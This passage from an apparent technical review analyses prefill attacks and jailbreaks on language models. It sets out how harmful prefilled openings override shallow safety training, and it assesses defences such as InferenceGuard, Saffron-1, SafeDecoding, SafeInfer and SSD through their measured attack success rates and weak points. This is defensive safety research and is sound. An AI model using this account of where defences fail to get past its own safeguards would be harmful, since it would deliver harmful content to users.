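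Ji and colleagues point out that the theory does not establish how many samples the search needs. If only one in ten thousand answers to a hostile prompt stays within budget, 512 independent samples will include no such answer 95% of the time. The search may do better than independent sampling because it selects partial answers and changes the distribution on its second try, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

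InferenceGuard was tested on 3,400 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with a budget of 10. It kept 91.04% of answers within budget on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The best-of-N and beam-search baselines produced more unsafe answers, even with the same budget tracker. About 9% of answers on Alpaca-7B went over budget because the search only approximates the optimal policy in the theorem.

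Both figures come from the same cost model that guided InferenceGuard's search, so harmful answers that the model misclassifies as safe count as safe. Wachi and colleagues describe the same contamination for filters. The tests included no jailbreaks, and Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to test them and to establish whether the guarantees still hold against them.

### When a prefill has already spent the budget

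Ji and colleagues don't discuss prefills, but the effect of one follows from their equations. Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 1, and the attacker's opening has a safety cost of 12. If the tracker counts the opening as part of the answer, the remaining budget z is −2 before the model has written a token. Costs are never negative, so z stays below zero. Every continuation then has infinite cost, so no policy has finite cost and the theorem no longer applies.

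The defence would also no longer favour a continuation that breaks off and refuses over one that completes the harmful answer. With the finite penalty used in practice, both get the same penalty, so the outcome depends mostly on what the base model tends to write after that opening. A reward model that marks the whole answer as harmful because of its opening fails in the same way.

Ji and colleagues met a milder form of this problem. They added the budget tracker to two rival methods that choose one token at a time, and found it ineffective because it had no influence while some budget remained, and the methods couldn't recover once the budget had run out. InferenceGuard avoids this in the text it generates by looking ahead and dropping continuations that would exceed the budget, but it can't drop an opening that the attacker wrote.

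If the opening uses 7 units instead of 12, 3 units of the budget remain. The guarantee still holds if the model can finish or refuse within those 3 units, but the rest of the answer has a stricter limit than usual.

The obvious repair is to start the budget at d after the prefill and count only the cost of the text the model adds. A policy of finite cost then exists if the model can refuse from that point at low cost. This seems the better choice, although the guarantee would no longer cover the full text the reader receives. The cost model must also assign a low cost to a late refusal, even though its input includes the harmful opening. Alternatively, the software could replace any answer that exhausts its budget with a fixed refusal. This works whatever the base model would have written, but the refusal no longer comes from the tilt or search.

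### A constraint on average cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a weaker constraint that is easier to satisfy. They score each answer by its helpfulness reward r minus μ times its safety cost c, and choose the multiplier μ so that the *expected* cost is at most a budget τ. For a fixed μ, the best policy is a reward tilt:

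π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − μ·c(x,y)) / β)

Here β is the usual KL penalty. The expected cost of this policy never increases as μ rises, so a binary search can find the smallest μ that meets the budget. The search uses several sampled answers to each prompt in a calibration set. Any existing decoding method can then use the combined score, but Chittepu and colleagues claim the exact interpretation only for methods that score whole answers, such as best-of-N. They call it a heuristic for token-by-token methods.

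The expectation in the constraint is taken over prompts as well as answers, so the guarantee doesn't cover a particular prompt chosen by an attacker. Suppose a harmful answer scores 1, a harmless one scores 0, and τ is 1%. A jailbreak that works every time could then make up 0.5% of the traffic without breaking the constraint, as long as no more than about 0.5% of the answers to other prompts were harmful. If the jailbreak was absent from the prompt distribution used for calibration, the constraint doesn't limit its success rate.

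The calibrated multiplier can also be far too small for hostile prompts. Suppose the base model answers each calibration prompt harmfully with probability 10%, and τ is again 1%. If helpfulness doesn't favour either kind of answer, the calibrated tilt divides the odds of harm by 11. On a hostile prompt with a base harm rate of 99%, the same tilt leaves a harm rate of 90%. A stricter budget would help, but the developer would be choosing it for attacks that the calibration prompts don't represent.

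Chittepu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated multiplier. The bound shrinks as the numbers of prompts and sampled answers grow, but it contains a constant that increases exponentially with the ratio of the combined score's possible size to β. Even if this ratio is 1, about 120,000 answers per prompt are needed to bring the sampling term below a tenth of the largest possible cost. Far fewer may be enough in practice, as with the bounds for sequential Monte Carlo.

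They warn that calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between the calibration prompts and those in deployment. As a precaution, they suggest repeating the calibration on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values of μ, but they don't analyse this theoretically. Resampling can allow for chance variation within the calibration set, but resamples of ordinary prompts won't contain a jailbreak.

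In their tests on the BeaverTails safety dataset with two 3-billion-parameter models, the expected cost under best-of-N crossed the budget at about the calibrated multiplier. This supports the method for prompts like those used in calibration, but the main tests did not include jailbreaks. On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with the calibrated multiplier had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among the decoding-time methods, based on scores from separate reward and cost models.

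The results were less favourable with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the Llama model, its ratings of best-of-N's harmlessness hardly changed whether the multiplier was 0, the calibrated 0.6 or 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. That may be right, but best-of-N may also have been partly selecting for features that affect cost models' scores and make little difference to how harmful an answer is.

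## Measurements of how prefilled text weakens refusal

The earlier examples used invented harm rates after a prefill. Qi and colleagues measured real ones in the 2024 study that introduced the idea of shallow alignment. They also looked at where in an answer safety training changes a model, which helps explain why a few words at the start can undo the effect of that training.

### Where in an answer safety training acts

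Qi and colleagues paired each of their 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each token of these answers, they compared a chat model's next-token probabilities with those of the pretrained model it came from. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar decline in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later.

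Ordinary training does little to change the later tokens. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

Qi and colleagues also ran the reverse test, placing a refusal opening at the start of answers by pretrained models without safety training. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the opening, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. "I apologize, but I cannot" had the largest effect on both models, lowering the log-odds of a harmful answer by 4.6 nats for Llama and 6.4 for Gemma. Since these models had no safety training for the opening to trigger, the test isolates the effect of the opening itself. Pretrained models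 have already learned that text beginning with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by raising the probability of such openings and changing little else.

A fine-tuning experiment supports this account. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's harm rate on plain requests from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original, with a much weaker constraint on later tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Most of the model's safety on plain requests evidently depended on the first few tokens. The protected model would presumably still comply with harmful requests when its response is prefilled, because the constraint did little to protect later tokens.

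### What a harmful opening does to the log-odds

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of a prefill by giving the Llama chat model the first k tokens of each prepared harmful answer and letting it write the rest. GPT-4 Turbo rated the results from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The weights and requests stayed the same, so the differences between rows in the table below come from the length of the prefill.

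| Prefilled tokens | Attack success rate | Shift from the plain request | Factor needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | – | – |
| 5 | 42.1% | 3.9 nats | 48 |
| 10 | 51.5% | 4.2 nats | 70 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 4.4 nats | 84 |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5 nats | 87 |

The last two columns are new calculations from the study's published percentages. The factor is the smallest exp(λR) that could bring harm back down to 1.5%, and the third column gives the corresponding λR in nats. These values assume perfect reward scores. If a late refusal scores only half the reward range above a harmful answer, the λR needed after forty prefilled tokens rises from 4.5 to 8.9.

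The starting harm rate is also uncertain. On plain requests it was 1.5% in one experiment and 0% in another. Finding no harmful answers among 330 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The forty-token shift would be 5.0 nats if the starting rate were 0.9%, and larger if it were lower.

Most of the shift comes from the first five tokens. The next 35 add only 0.6 nats, and the difference between 20 and 40 tokens is within the variation between runs. Forty tokens make roughly two sentences, so the second sentence adds almost nothing. This doesn't look like the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, in which each sentence adds a constant amount of evidence, estimated at 5 nats or more.

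Part of the levelling-off may come from the judge. The pretrained Llama model had no safety training, yet only 68.6% of its answers to plain requests got the top rating. Some of the chat model's "safe" answers after a prefill were probably weak attempts to comply rather than refusals. A ceiling like this hides any further weakening of refusal. Longer prefills could also have different effects, and tests of Any-Depth Alignment, a defence covered in a later section, use prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

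The earlier tilt with a factor of 1000 would lower the forty-token success rate from 57% to 0.13%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it gives every request the same 57% chance of a harmful answer. If instead 57% of the requests had a harm probability of 0.9999 and the others almost none, the average before the tilt would be the same, but the harm rate after it would be 52%.

There is weak evidence, from three runs at each length, that the requests do differ in this way. If each request had the same chance of success, the rates from repeated runs of 330 requests would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. The reported standard deviations are 0.9, 1.6, 2.5 and 0.4, which suggests that many requests nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Measuring the harm probability of each request separately would settle the question, and a developer choosing λ needs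 those separate probabilities much more than the average.

The sampling settings could make the same results too pessimistic. Qi and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 60% of the probability at each step. If a compliant token had a probability of 65% and the first word of a refusal had 35%, their sampler would never choose the refusal. A tilt applied before this cut-off could still raise the refusal's probability enough for it to be sampled.

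### Teaching a model to turn back

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. They collected 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal directly followed the instruction in half of the training examples, and followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the other half. Only the refusal counted towards the training objective, so the model learned to stop a harmful answer without learning to write one. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with answers it had given before this training.

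| Prefilled tokens | Before training | After training | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% | 3.2 nats |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% | 3.6 nats |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% | 3.6 nats |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% | 3.3 nats |

The fall, again calculated from the percentages, is nearly the same at every length, as it would be for a tilt with a factor of about 30. But all four lengths are within the range used in training, so the table doesn't show how the model handles a prefill of several hundred tokens. The baseline is the untouched chat model, so some of the gain could also come from more training on refusals in general.

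Bach and colleagues tested the same remedy on a different set of requests, with people judging the answers. It lowered the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 23.0% to 0.8%, a drop of 3.6 nats in log-odds, which is close to the original result despite the change of benchmark and judge.

Training the model to recover from a compliant opening helped less against adversarial prompts. One attack optimises the prompt to raise the probability of such an opening. Its success rate on the original benchmark was 36.5% before the training and 18.4% after it, a fall of only 0.9 nats. On AdvBench the rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, or 2.1 nats. This may be because the training examples had plain prompts, whereas the attacker's prompt is still in the context when the model could return to refusing.

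Usefulness declined only slightly. The share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That comparison uses ordinary instructions, so it provides little evidence about needless refusals of borderline requests.

### Whether any safety training survives the opening

If safety training worked like a perfect tilt with two reward levels, it would lower the log-odds of harm by the same amount with and without a prefill. On plain requests, the log-odds for the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B differ by 5.0 nats. For the same difference to hold after a prefill of forty harmful tokens, the pretrained model would have to give a harmful answer 99.5% of the time. That seems too high, given how often its answers to plain requests fell short of the top rating. Safety training therefore probably lowers the log-odds less with a prefill than without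 one.

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the remaining effect more directly in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. They compared Vicuna-13B, which they treated as aligned, with Wizard-Vicuna-13B, treated as unaligned, at several prefill lengths. Vicuna-13B did no better, and they concluded that current safety alignment is ineffective against prefills.

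With six prefilled tokens, the attack succeeded on 90.4% of AdvBench requests with Vicuna-13B and on 20.0% with Llama 2 13B, a difference of 3.6 nats in log-odds. Something about Llama 2, most likely its safety training, evidently still prevented most attacks from succeeding. The comparison does not isolate safety training, because the two are separate fine-tuned models with different training data. Vicuna was also a poor choice for testing alignment in general.

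Bach and colleagues also found signs that some effect of the training survives a prefill. At each token, they compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with its pretrained version, and made tokens less likely in proportion to how much more the pretrained version favoured them. This resembles a token-by-token reward tilt in which the reward is the change that training made to each token's probability. With four prefilled tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, a drop of 6.1 nats in log-odds. Exaggerating the difference between the two models should help only if the chat version still favours safer tokens than the pretrained version does after the prefill. So the training seems to have left a preference for safer continuations that was too weak to stop the answer by itself.

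However, a strong penalty could also have produced broken text, which the raters would count as safe. Scores on most ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than a point or two, but those benchmarks don't test how the model writes after a harmful opening.

### Larger shifts in newer models

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to training signals that weaken at later positions in an answer. To gauge incomplete training, they count the tokens that are more probable under the pretrained model than under the aligned one. In hostile contexts they count about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. It's not clear that this count measures incomplete training, because any two different distributions must each give a higher probability to some tokens, and the count is highest at the start of the answer, where safety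 training changed the model most.

Whatever the explanation, their training method had a large effect. It lowers the scores of the 100 tokens that the pretrained model favours most strongly in harmful contexts, and trains the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the aligned model. They tested it on 384 AdvBench requests, prefilling the whole compliant opening that the benchmark supplies for each request instead of only the four tokens used above. People rated the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if its answer received the highest harm rating.

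| Model | Before training | After training | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% | 4.1 nats |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% | 4.0 nats |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 2.0 nats |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 4.8 nats |

Llama 2, the model behind much of the early evidence, was by far the most resistant of the four before this training. Bringing Qwen 3 8B's harm rate back from 96.1% to 1.5% would take a tilt of 7.4 nats, or a factor of about 1,600. The factor for Llama 2 after forty tokens in the earlier table was 87. This calculation also uses averages, so it could understate the tilt that the worst requests need. On Llama 2, the new method barely differs from the remedy of Qi and colleagues, since harm rates of 0.5% and 0.8% amount to two and three harmful answers out of 384 requests.

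For Qwen 3, Bach and colleagues also measured the share of answers that contained explicit reasoning about safety. It rose from 37.8% to 60.2% after the training, which they interpret as a shift towards deliberation that prevents harm. But 15% of the trained model's answers with such reasoning were harmful, compared with 18% of those without it. The harm rate fell by nearly as much in answers where the model didn't reason about safety, so the reasoning may not have caused much of the improvement.

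In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned aligned models on ordinary instructions, which weakened the models' safety, and then tried to restore it. Prefills succeeded 44.5% of the time after the repair, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% after three rival methods and 47.4% before fine-tuning. They do not name the model for these figures, but it was probably Llama 3.1 8B with four prefilled tokens, because its success rate in the decoding test was nearly the same, at 47.5%.

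This design measures how much of the safety lost in fine-tuning a repair restores, so the baseline is the original model's 47.4% compliance rate after prefills. The repair brought compliance back to about that rate, while the rival methods stayed 0.9 to 1.1 nats above it. A model that complies after almost half of all prefills is still very vulnerable to them, even if it has regained all the safety it lost.

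### How the judge and the prefilled text affect the result

The choice of judge can change the measured shift by about as much as adding several tokens of prefill. Xue and colleagues scored answers by Llama 3.1 8B after six prefilled tokens, using both a list of refusal phrases and a trained model judge. The attack success rate was 73.1% by the phrase list and 22.9% by the model judge. The gap is 2.2 nats, so a developer who relied on the phrase list would choose a tilt about nine times as strong as one who relied on the model judge. For Vicuna-13B, the two scores were almost equal, at 90.4% and 91.3%.

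Subtracting the compliance rate without a prefill from the rate with one gives a cleaner measure of what the prefill adds. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which proposes training methods against prefills and other attacks, does this for 23 prefills per harmful request. The subtraction keeps a model that already complies with plain requests from looking especially vulnerable to prefilling. But the difference is in percentage points, so a rise from 1% to 50% counts as 49 points and a rise from 0.01% to 1% as about one, although both raise the log-odds by 4.6 nats. Someone choosing λ would want the change in log-odds as well.

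In all of these experiments, the researchers took the opening from a jailbroken model, a model with its refusals removed, or a benchmark's list of compliant phrases. Another opening could shift the target model further, particularly if the attacker had adapted it to that model. The experiments also didn't measure how often a model would begin refusing after a harmful opening that it had written itself. The tilted model's behaviour without a prefill depends on that rate, and tests that use another model's text may estimate it poorly.

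Averages over several models also hide large differences between them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested five models with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Its training method lowered the average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, three of the models stayed at or below 5.5% at every length, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%. The paper concludes that some models may need training specifically against prefills.

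*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, published in February 2026, reports that prefilling still worked against all major current open-weight models, and that the large reasoning models that resisted generic prefills to some extent were still vulnerable to tailored ones.

Closed models can also become more susceptible from one version to the next. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to prefills and harmful system prompts, although resistance to misuse and most other alignment measures improved. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that more reliably refuses harmful requests without a prefill will also recover more reliably from a harmful prefill.

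## Tests of defences that reweight tokens or search among answers

Search and reweighting work best on a prefilled answer when the model sometimes starts refusing without help, and some of the models in the last section seldom did. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether search can find those rare refusals. They prefilled the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, let Llama 3 8B write at most 32 more, and used Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, as the reward model. The prefilled openings came from the dataset that Qi and colleagues built for their prefill tests. The safety score excluded the prefilled tokens, so a harmful opening couldn't by itself give every continuation a low score.

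### Why tree search did worse than best-of-N

Qiu and colleagues compared best-of-N with two methods that had done well on reasoning tasks. Beam search extends several partial answers, tries several continuations of each and keeps those with the highest reward. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations and chooses which branch to follow based on results further along each branch. With about 90 trillion floating-point operations (TFLOP) of compute, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, about 70% against beam search and about 80% against tree search.

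They attribute this to the two search methods calling the reward model too often. The reward model scores one text per call, so choosing among K possible next tokens takes K calls, and the search repeats this at every step. Best-of-N needs only one call per finished answer. When beam search tried four continuations of each partial answer instead of two, the attack success rate fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but computation rose by a factor of 2.6, from 122 to 320 TFLOP.

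They also claim that more exploration makes search less efficient, but the evidence for this is weaker. They define efficiency as log(limit/compute) divided by the attack success rate, where the limit is a compute ceiling they chose. With their ceiling of 500 TFLOP, beam search scores 1.80 with two continuations and 0.80 with four. With a ceiling of 5,000 TFLOP, it would score 4.75 and 4.89, reversing the ranking. So we can't use this measure to tell whether the extra exploration was worth the added compute.

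The test was also small, using only a tenth of the dataset, and the published rates fit a sample of 32 requests. Looking two steps further ahead lowered tree search's success rate from 90.6% to 87.5%, a difference of one request in a sample that size. But the three methods ranked in the same order on the full dataset, so best-of-N's advantage is probably real.

The compute needed for reward calls may not be the whole explanation. A safety classifier scores only the text written so far, whereas the value V of a prefix depends on how the answer is likely to continue. Two unfinished answers can look equally harmless even when one is about to become a refusal and the other is about to give instructions, so a search that uses these scores has little basis for ranking the first higher. In reasoning tasks, a wrong step often appears before the final answer, which would make early selection more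 useful.

### One call for every next token

Qiu and colleagues propose Saffron-1, a method that replaces the usual reward model with one that predicts a reward for every token in the vocabulary in a single call. They made this model by fine-tuning Llama Guard on four million of its own scores, computed at successive points in a collection of dialogues. Each example trains only the prediction for the token that came next in the dialogue. Most predictions fell within one point of Llama Guard's own score on a scale from −10 to 10.

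The search keeps N partial answers. It extends each one with the most probable next tokens, up to a combined probability of about 80%, and keeps the N extensions with the highest predicted reward. It never chooses tokens that were absent from the training dialogues, because their predicted rewards are unreliable. To save computation, it stores the shared beginnings of the partial answers only once.

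Saffron-1 uses base probability to select candidate tokens but not to choose among them, so within the candidate set it behaves more like an infinitely strong token-by-token tilt than one with a fixed λ. But if the model gives a compliant token a probability of 85%, that token is the only candidate, and the search can't choose a different one until it reaches a position where the model is less certain. Immune's limit of ten candidates has a similar effect, though it still allows a token with a probability of 15% to be considered.

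The main comparison gave every method about as much computation as best-of-N with 32 samples.

| Method | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-32 | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 lowered the log-odds of harm by 2.2 nats on the first dataset and 2.5 on the second, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 for best-of-32. On a subset of Harmful HEx-PHI, it needed about 60 TFLOP to bring the attack success rate down to 40%, while the best competing method needed about 190. Four in ten attacks on the harder dataset still succeeded against Saffron-1.

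If each request had an 89.7% chance of a harmful answer and the reward model were perfect, best-of-32 would return a harmful answer only 3% of the time, when all 32 samples were harmful. The actual rate was 58%. Either the model almost never refused some requests after the prefill, or Llama Guard often scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The published rates don't show which explanation is right, and more samples would help only with the first.

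Widening Saffron-1's search lowered the attack success rate with diminishing returns, from 82.7% with one partial answer to 66.7% with four, 49.7% with sixteen and 33.6% with 64. At the average pace over this range, halving the rate requires a search about 24 times as wide. One would expect this slow decline if the remaining requests were increasingly resistant to the defence.

Llama 3 8B seems hard to protect. After training with the method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, it still had attack success rates of 83.5% to 87.5% with prefills, although the same training worked well on three other models. Saffron-1's rate was lower, at 40.9%, but the two studies used different requests and prefills, so the rates are not directly comparable.

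Some of the apparent safety may also come from the short answers. An answer that stays vague for 32 tokens and then gives harmful instructions would count as safe. Qiu and colleagues don't name the judge that scored the final answers, and if it was Llama Guard, the search was optimising something very close to the test score. Choosing by predicted reward could also favour answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The bounds that Wachi and colleagues prove on safety hacking don't cover beam search or tree search.

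All of Qiu and colleagues' reported tests used prefills rather than adversarial prompts, and none measured needless refusals. They illustrate the quality of the answers with selected examples, in which Saffron-1's refusals are more varied than those of a model trained with Qi and colleagues' remedy. About 77% of that model's answers began with the same sentence. More varied refusals are not evidence of how Saffron-1 handles harmless questions that sound dangerous.

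### Changing the first few tokens

Other defences change the next-token probabilities with a second language model instead of a reward model. An early example is *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which reports that under attacks on the prompt, the first words of a refusal often remained among the most probable tokens, even when a compliant word such as "Sure" dominated.

To raise the probability of those words, they train an expert, which is a copy of the model with stronger refusals. They collect 36 harmful queries, have the original model answer them, keep only the answers that GPT-4 accepts as refusals, and fine-tune the copy on the result. At each of the first few tokens, SafeDecoding then combines the original probability p with the expert's probability p′:

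new p = p + α·(p′ − p)

The method considers only tokens that rank high in both models and renormalises their probabilities. Xu and colleagues use it only for the first few tokens, then let the original model continue alone, because applying it throughout would take more computation and could make the answers too cautious.

This formula behaves differently from a reward tilt. Suppose α is 0.8 and the expert starts a refusal with probability 90%. If the original model does so with probability 1%, the combined probability is 72%, and it is still 72% if an attacker lowers the original model's probability to one in a million. A tilt with a factor of 1000 would give 91% in the first case and only 0.1% in the second. An attacker therefore gains little by shifting the original model further, provided that the expert still refuses in the same context and the refusal token remains a candidate.

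Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models from 2023 against six attacks on the prompt, but not against prefills. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) later tested it against both in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding lowered the average success rate of three prompt attacks from 74.7% to 1.3%. With 20 prefilled tokens, the success rate was 68.8% with or without SafeDecoding. Results were similar for prefills of 10 and 40 tokens, and for the tests on two Llama 2 models.

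The expert's training likely explains this. The expert learned to refuse at the start of an answer, and its 36 training queries didn't teach it to stop once a harmful answer was under way. After a prefill, it probably gives the next tokens much the same probabilities as the original model does, so combining the two changes little. Even if the expert favoured refusing at that point, it would have only a few tokens in which to affect the answer.

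### Subtracting a harmful model

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEINFER*, instead fine-tune a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Throughout decoding, they then lower the probability of next tokens that this harmful copy favours.

Before this reweighting, SafeInfer changes the model's hidden state. Banerjee and colleagues run the model on examples of harmful questions with safe answers, average the activity of selected attention heads, and add the result to the hidden state at the ninth layer. The reweighting seems to account for most of the drop in harmful answers. On one set of harmful requests that asked for answers in the form of instructions, Llama 2 answered harmfully 86.9% of the time without a defence. The rate was 87.7% with only the hidden-state change, 28.3% with only reweighting, and 16.6% with both.

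The same combination lowered Mistral 7B's rate on these requests much less, from 57.6% to 46.3%. In log-odds, the rate fell by 3.5 nats for Llama 2 and 0.5 for Mistral. Mistral's own distribution may have contained fewer refusals for the subtraction to amplify.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested Llama 2 against five attacks on the prompt. On AdvBench requests, SafeInfer lowered the average success rate from 38.2% to 2.8%, while SafeDecoding lowered it to 9.0%. On HarmEval, a benchmark they introduced, no attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against SafeInfer. But they also used HarmEval to build the harmful copy and the safe examples, so AdvBench is the fairer test. They didn't test prefills. SafeInfer could help against them because its correction continues after the opening, unlike SafeDecoding's, but how much it would help is unknown.

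### A small expert that has learned to turn back

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) builds on the idea that if SafeDecoding fails after a prefill because its expert can't recover, an expert that can recover should do better. Wang and colleagues use Qi and colleagues' remedy to train a small model, TinyLlama 1.1B, to break off harmful answers. They then use it to steer a larger model without changing the larger model's weights.

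SSD borrows from speculative sampling, a technique for generating text faster. The small model proposes three tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all three positions in a single pass. SSD combines the two models' probabilities with SafeDecoding's formula and keeps the proposed tokens until one disagrees with the combined distribution. After every seven tokens, it calculates the share of proposals that were accepted, called the match ratio, and uses it to choose between two modes:

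- When the ratio is high, the models agree, so the request is probably harmless. SSD draws mainly on tokens that both models rank highly and gives the expert a weight of 0.3. If none of the large model's favourite tokens are on the shared list, SSD uses the large model's own list.
- When the ratio is low, the expert is probably trying to refuse. SSD then considers the top ten tokens from *either* model and raises the expert's weight to 0.8, or to 2 for Vicuna.

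The wider list in the safer mode matters because it lets the expert introduce a refusal that the large model ranks too low to consider. Immune and Saffron-1 can't do this, since their candidates all come from the base model. SSD starts in the more helpful mode, however, so the first seven tokens after a prefill get only the weaker correction. (The pseudocode in the appendix assigns the modes the other way round, presumably by mistake, and anyone implementing SSD should follow the main text.)

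The prefill tests used the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues' dataset. Each cell below gives the attack success rate without and with SSD. The log-odds were calculated from these rates for this report.

| Model | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | Fall in log-odds at 10, 20 and 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% → 3.6% | 34.2% → 5.8% | 34.6% → 9.7% | 2.6, 2.1, 1.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.2% → 3.3% | 32.4% → 5.5% | 27.9% → 8.2% | 2.3, 2.1, 1.5 |
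| Vicuna 7B | 68.2% → 10.9% | 68.8% → 10.3% | 65.8% → 14.6% | 2.9, 3.0, 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% → 2.5% | 49.8% → 5.9% | 50.2% → 4.7% | 3.5, 2.8, 3.0 |

On every model, SSD had less effect with 40 prefilled tokens than with ten. The attack's success rate without the defence rose only slightly or not at all, so most of the change came from the defence. The expert reads the same prefill as the large model, and a longer harmful opening probably weakens the expert's tendency to refuse as well. Wang and colleagues also observe that the two models behave more alike as the text gets longer. This makes SSD less likely to detect a disagreement and reduces the difference it can use to correct the answer.

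Giving the expert more weight helped very little. With 20 prefilled tokens on Llama 2 7B, raising its weight in the safer mode from 0.6 to 2.0 lowered the attack success rate only from 6.4% to 5.2%. Raising its weight in the helpful mode to 0.6 made the defence slightly worse, with an attack success rate of 8.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stronger expert raises the match ratio on some harmful requests, so SSD is less likely to switch to the safer mode.

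Qi and colleagues' remedy, which trains the large model directly, gave mixed results. On Vicuna, it left prefill success rates of 20.6% to 26.7%, roughly twice those under SSD. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered them to between 0.9% and 2.4%, better than SSD, but the model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 81.8 to 10.3, compared with 75.2 under SSD. Wang and colleagues scored these answers by the words they shared with the reference solutions, which may penalise changes in style as well as wrong answers, though it's hard to attribute such a large drop to style.

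On Vicuna, SSD reduced the average success rate of the same three hostile-prompt attacks from 74.7% to 12.0%, compared with 1.3% under SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues attribute SSD's weaker result to differences in conversational style between TinyLlama and Vicuna. SafeDecoding avoided that mismatch because its expert was a copy of Vicuna. Someone who had tested only hostile prompts would choose SafeDecoding and have no protection against prefills.

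A defence can also insert a fixed refusal instead of looking for one in the model's distribution. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests a monitor that checks the model's internal state while it writes and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal when the state looks harmful. This works even if the base model would never have broken off the answer itself. Five kinds of defence that judged only the prompt had all failed against prefills. Adding the monitor to one of them lowered the attacks' success rate from 68% to 8% on a Mistral model and from 53% to 0% on a Llama model. These tests used standard prefill templates, which may be easier to recognise than openings written for a particular request.

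### What the published figures can be compared with

The table below summarizes the main results. Wang and colleagues' rates for hostile prompts are averages over three attacks, and Banerjee and colleagues' are averages over five. Both groups measured needless refusals on Llama 2 7B using XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Method | Where it acts | Attack and model | Attack success before → after | Needless refusals before → after | Extra computation |
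|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | Whole answers | 10-token prefill, Llama 3 8B | 89.7% → 58.2% | Not measured | 32 answers |
| Saffron-1 | Every new token | 10-token prefill, Llama 3 8B | 89.7% → 40.9% | Not measured | About the same as best-of-32 |
| SafeDecoding | First few tokens | Hostile prompts, Vicuna | 74.7% → 1.3% | 20.0% → 28.4% | 7% more time per token |
| SafeDecoding | First few tokens | 20-token prefill, Vicuna | 68.8% → 68.8% | 20.0% → 28.4% | 7% more time per token |
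| SafeInfer | Hidden state and every token | Hostile prompts, Llama 2 7B | 38.2% → 2.8% | 17.8% → 20.1% | A second full-size model |
| SSD | Every new token | Hostile prompts, Vicuna | 74.7% → 12.0% | 20.0% → 20.8% | 8% less time per token |
| SSD | Every new token | 20-token prefill, Vicuna | 68.8% → 10.3% | 20.0% → 20.8% | 8% less time per token |

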